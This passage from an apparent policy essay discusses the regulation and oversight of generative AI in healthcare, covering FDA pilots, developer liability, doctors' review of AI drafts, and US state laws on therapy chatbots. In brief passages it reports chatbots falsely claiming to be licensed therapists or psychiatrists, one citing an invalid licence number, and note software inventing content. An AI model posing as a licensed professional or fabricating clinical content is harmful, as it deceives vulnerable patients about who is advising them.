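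By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. Many companies stick to administrative tools that avoid device regulation. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," a lawyer told the outlet. But a pilot programme called TEMPO lets some companies release devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. The pilot is openly an experiment, so van de Poel's conditions for acceptable experiments apply, including that patients know what they are taking part in and can withdraw.

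In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation already covers any system with a declared medical purpose, whether or not its outputs vary. It will remain the main safeguard until the AI Act's postponed duties begin. However, the Regulation dates from 2017, and its drafters are unlikely to have considered software that composes new medical advice.

### The company behind the model

The maker of the epilepsy chatbot may well rent its language model from a larger company. Covington reports that the FDA intends to evaluate the finished device and hold its maker responsible for it. This makes sense because the same model can be safe for explaining a diagnosis and dangerous for setting a dose. But the device maker may not know how the larger company trained the model or when the model will change, and a change could invalidate the device maker's tests.

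As a partial remedy, the FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it confidential files on matters such as known failures and plans for updates. Device makers could then refer to a file without seeing it. Hall Render stresses that a file would not clear the model for any medical use. But because the scheme would be voluntary, a developer with embarrassing test results could stay out of it.

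A developer that knowingly sells access to its model for medical devices should tell the device makers about updates in advance, keep the old version running while they repeat their tests, and pass on failures that other customers have found. A device maker that can't get these terms should choose another model.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be held responsible for generative AI medical devices. In comments to the FDA, they argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate these devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This position clearly serves their interests, but they are right about testing, because a doctor who sees 500 outputs a year has little chance of noticing an error that occurs once in 10,000. A doctor who signs an output without reading it is still at fault.

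Business groups worry more about strict rules. A badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Legislators have not settled who is liable when a tool does harm. Manatt's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that many states introduced bills on this in 2026, but none had passed by midyear.

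### Whether a doctor's review is enough

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Yang and Xu warn that clinicians under time pressure may rely too much on language models and that their own judgment may weaken.

*Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Akgün and Akgün, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave 20 language models prompts containing false medical information. The models accepted it 31.7% of the time, and 46.1% when it was written in the formal language of a hospital discharge note. This is good evidence against using a second model as the only check on the first. The experiment did not measure how often doctors make the same mistake, but the result is a reason to find out.

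In one randomised trial, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy. The doctors may have accepted wrong suggestions or ignored right ones, so the result does not measure automation bias. But it means a developer cannot assume that a doctor and a model together will do as well as the better of the two would alone.

*Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 sources, found that patients generally supported AI as long as clinicians kept oversight, although only eight of the studies included patients. It also found that software that writes clinical notes can reduce paperwork but sometimes invents content, which gives clinicians more to verify.

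Time spent checking a draft reduces the time the software saves. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to write a discharge summary, six to check an AI-generated draft against the patient's record, and one to skim it. A hospital that buys the software to save nine minutes per patient is relying on doctors to skim, even if its policy requires a full check.

A developer can measure how well the review works. Let *e* be the share of drafts with a serious error and *c* the share of those errors that doctors catch. The share of patients who leave with an uncaught error is

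*e* × (1 − *c*)

If 4% of drafts have a serious error and the hospital can tolerate 0.1%, doctors have to catch 97.5% of the errors. To measure the share they actually catch, the developer can plant known errors in test drafts and have doctors review them at the end of a normal shift. If the doctors catch 70%, 1.2% of patients would leave with a serious error, which is twelve times too many. The developer would have to reduce the error rate in its drafts to about 0.33% for this review to be enough. It should then repeat the test, because doctors may check less carefully once errors become rare.

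The software can also comment on the clinician's work instead of doing it first. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that gives clinicians feedback as they treat patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that an early version brought some qualitative improvements in care. Penda then worked on prompting clinicians at key decisions without causing alert fatigue, in which staff ignore warnings because there are too many. A clinician who has already reached a view can compare the software's comment with it. If the software misses a problem, the patient still gets the care the clinician had planned.

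A doctor's review can fulfill part of the developer's duty, but only for errors that tests show doctors catch. The developer remains responsible for errors that a reasonable reviewer would miss, such as when a summary omits a fact that appears only on page 60 of the patient's record.

### A framework tested on a discharge summary

Akgün and Akgün propose that hospitals classify a language model's outputs before they start using the model. Their framework has four tiers, each with its own check. The table applies the framework to an invented discharge summary for a man recovering from pneumonia.

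| Tier | Sentence in the summary | Check the framework requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft or summary | "He was admitted with pneumonia and treated with clarithromycin." | A clinician reviews it before it goes out. |
| 2. Reminder | "A repeat chest X-ray is due in six weeks." | The source is traceable, and a log records whether the clinician acted. |
| 3. Hypothesis | "His weight loss may have another cause, such as cancer." | A clinician validates it independently and records the reason for accepting or rejecting it. |
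| 4. Evidence claim | "Clarithromycin is contraindicated with simvastatin." | It cites primary evidence, and the institution audits it formally. |

The classification is useful because these sentences look equally reliable. The doctor who treated the man can confirm the first from memory but may need to look up the fourth.

The framework is harder to apply. A hospital assigns each system a tier in advance, based on its intended use. If the system produces output that belongs in a higher tier, the stricter requirements apply to the whole interaction. The sentence about simvastatin would therefore put the entire summary in Tier 4. Summaries often mention drug interactions, so the hospital would have to audit a great many of them. It would be more practical to apply the stricter check only to that sentence, or to let the software include interactions only when it can copy them from a drug database.

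A more serious problem is that the tiers depend on the kind of claim, while some of the worst errors are omissions. Suppose the man's doctors stopped his blood thinner because he was bleeding, and the draft leaves this out. Nothing in the text triggers a higher tier, so the summary gets only the quick review for drafts, and his family doctor renews the prescription. Akgün and Akgün also tell hospitals to ask how much harm a wrong output could do and whether anyone could reverse it. A hospital that asked this about missing facts would notice the danger. The developer could then make the software fill in a fixed list for every patient, including allergies, stopped medicines and pending test results, and mark any item it could not find.

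An "epistemic placebo" is oversight that looks good on paper but lacks something it needs to work. Real oversight has a competent, designated reviewer, a defined process, enforceable consequences for skipping it, and a record of what the reviewer decided. A button marked "Reviewed" that anyone can click without opening the summary lacks at least the designated reviewer and the defined process. A developer that supplies such a button and then cites human review as its safeguard shares the blame for the placebo. A hospital could meet all four requirements and still have doctors who miss most errors, so it also needs to measure the share of errors they catch.

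The framework divides the remaining work among four parties. Developers validate the model and manage its updates. Hospitals are accountable for classifying and verifying outputs, detecting harm and keeping records. Clinical teams do the daily checking, and outside auditors examine the records and the detection of harm. Requiring an owner for every task is sensible, but developers should share responsibility for detecting harm. If a fault injures one patient in each of thirty hospitals, each hospital may attribute its case to chance, and only the developer can connect the cases.

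Akgün and Akgün say their proposal still needs testing. They also report that the World Health Organization's guidance on these models lists automation bias among the risks and calls for independent audits. In clinics with few resources, they would limit language models to the first two tiers unless an outside body can help with oversight. That would protect patients from poorly checked suggestions, but it could deny diagnostic help to the places with the fewest specialists. Penda's clinicians use AI for more than drafts and reminders.

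### Scripted and generative systems for mental health

A doctor can read an AI-generated discharge summary before it leaves the hospital. But a harmful reply from a therapy chatbot usually reaches the patient before any professional sees it, because the conversation itself is the treatment.

An FDA advisory committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative devices for mental health. Mondaq reports that the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none for mental health conditions. MedTech Dive reports that the committee heard of a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users said they were already using one for their mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA has since listed guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among its plans.

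A developer of a mental health chatbot can avoid unforeseen replies by using a scripted system, which chooses from replies that people wrote in advance. If there are 500, a psychologist can read all of them before release. The developer still can't foresee what users will type, so a scripted system fails mainly by giving a reply that doesn't fit. Someone who writes "I can't do this any more" may get the same answer whether they mean a job or their life. Penda had a similar problem in general medicine, where its earlier rule-based reminders didn't work well across the variety of cases its clinicians saw.

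A generative system can respond to what a person wrote. Elyoseph, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *An Ethical Perspective on the Democratization of Mental Health With Generative AI*, expect benefits from replies that suit a person's language, culture and circumstances. They also warn that a model may combine schools of therapy convincingly with no evidence that the combination works, and that patients may trust its answers over their own experience.

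Ordinary advice can also be dangerous for people who use a specialised service. Suppose someone recovering from anorexia asks a generative chatbot how to eat more healthily, and it suggests a daily calorie limit. Many people could follow that advice safely, and a fact-checking program might not flag it. A developer that offers the chatbot to people with eating disorders can foresee this kind of answer and has to test for it with specialists.

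Whether the developer should prefer the script depends on how much more a generative system would help. If, for every 10,000 users, the generative system would help 1,000 more people than the script but seriously harm five more, it does more good on balance only if one serious harm counts for less than 200 times the typical benefit. That may be true if the benefit is relief from depression and the harm is a bad week, but not if the benefit is a slightly better mood and the harm is a suicide.

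A developer can use scripted replies for some parts of a conversation and generated replies for others. When a user mentions suicide, the system should ask whether they are in immediate danger, give a working phone number, and bring in a person. New wording adds little to these replies, so the developer should script them. When a user wants to talk through a quarrel with a sister, a script is of little use and a clumsy reply usually does limited harm. But the software has to recognise which situation it is in. If it misses 5% of messages about suicide, the users who sent them get generated replies, so the developer still has to make those replies safe for them.

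A developer that replaces a chatbot's script with a generative model has made a new product. Trial results for the scripted version are not evidence that the new one works, even if the name and logo are the same. A charity or clinic that offers a supplier's chatbot should therefore have a contract that forbids such a change without its consent.

### State laws on AI therapy

American states have moved faster than the FDA, mainly by using their power to license mental health professionals. Their laws take three approaches.

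| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict AI from providing therapy | Illinois and Nevada from 2025; Colorado, Maine and Vermont from summer 2026; Rhode Island from January 2027 |
| Forbid AI from posing as a mental health professional | Tennessee and Idaho, both enacted in spring 2026; Nevada's law also does this |
| Allow chatbots under conditions | Utah requires disclosure that the chatbot is AI and limits the sharing of users' data; New York requires disclosure and a response to signs of self-harm |

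Most of the 2026 dates come from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), and the information on Idaho's law comes from MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Nevada imposes civil penalties of $15,000 for violations (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). A product that is legal in one state can bring criminal liability in another (Lopopolo, 2026).

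A ban on posing as a professional is the easiest of these for a developer to obey. In 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies after investigators found Character.AI chatbots that claimed to be licensed medical professionals, including psychiatrists. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, one said it was licensed in the state and gave an invalid licence number. Fortune (2026) reports that the state asked a court to stop the chatbots from unlawfully practising medicine.

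Users can create their own characters on the app, so the company could not have foreseen which one would invent a licence number. But it could easily have foreseen that users would create psychiatrist characters and ask about their qualifications. A chatbot's claim to hold a psychiatrist's licence is false in every conversation, whereas a drug dose may be right for one patient and wrong for another. The developer can test for such claims with a few hundred questions and block them with a filter.

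Bans on AI therapy are harder to apply because legislators have to define therapy. Nevada's ban covers systems programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it, according to DLA Piper (2025). The developer of a general chatbot can argue that it never programmed the system to provide such care. The law could then shut down a specialised app that employs psychologists, while people could still confide in a general chatbot that wasn't designed for mental health care.

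The best argument against strict limits is that many people have no access to a therapist. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* cites the shortage of providers in the United States and mentions studies in which therapy chatbots improved users' symptoms. Elyoseph and colleagues add that cost, distance, language and culture keep people from getting care in rich and poor countries alike. Karin Andrea Stephan, who runs the mental health chatbot app Earkick, told Newsday that millions of people use these tools "and they're not going back", which is probably true even though she has a commercial interest in saying so.

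Suppose a ban closes an app with 10,000 users. If 1,000 of them find a therapist, 5,000 turn to a general chatbot and 4,000 get no help, the ban does good only if the app was worse for users than that mix of outcomes. An untested app that encourages delusions may well have been worse, but one with good trial results and staff who can take over in a crisis probably was not.

The shortage of therapists does not excuse developers from producing those trial results, because people without a therapist may have nobody else to notice if a chatbot is making them worse. The shortage is a reason to write laws that allow tested and supervised systems. Maine's law targets AI therapy offered without a licensed professional, and Vermont's targets AI that delivers mental health services independently, so both seem to leave some room for such systems. Legislators would still have to specify how much supervision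 is enough, since one therapist working 40 hours a week with 10,000 users could give each of them about 14 seconds a week.
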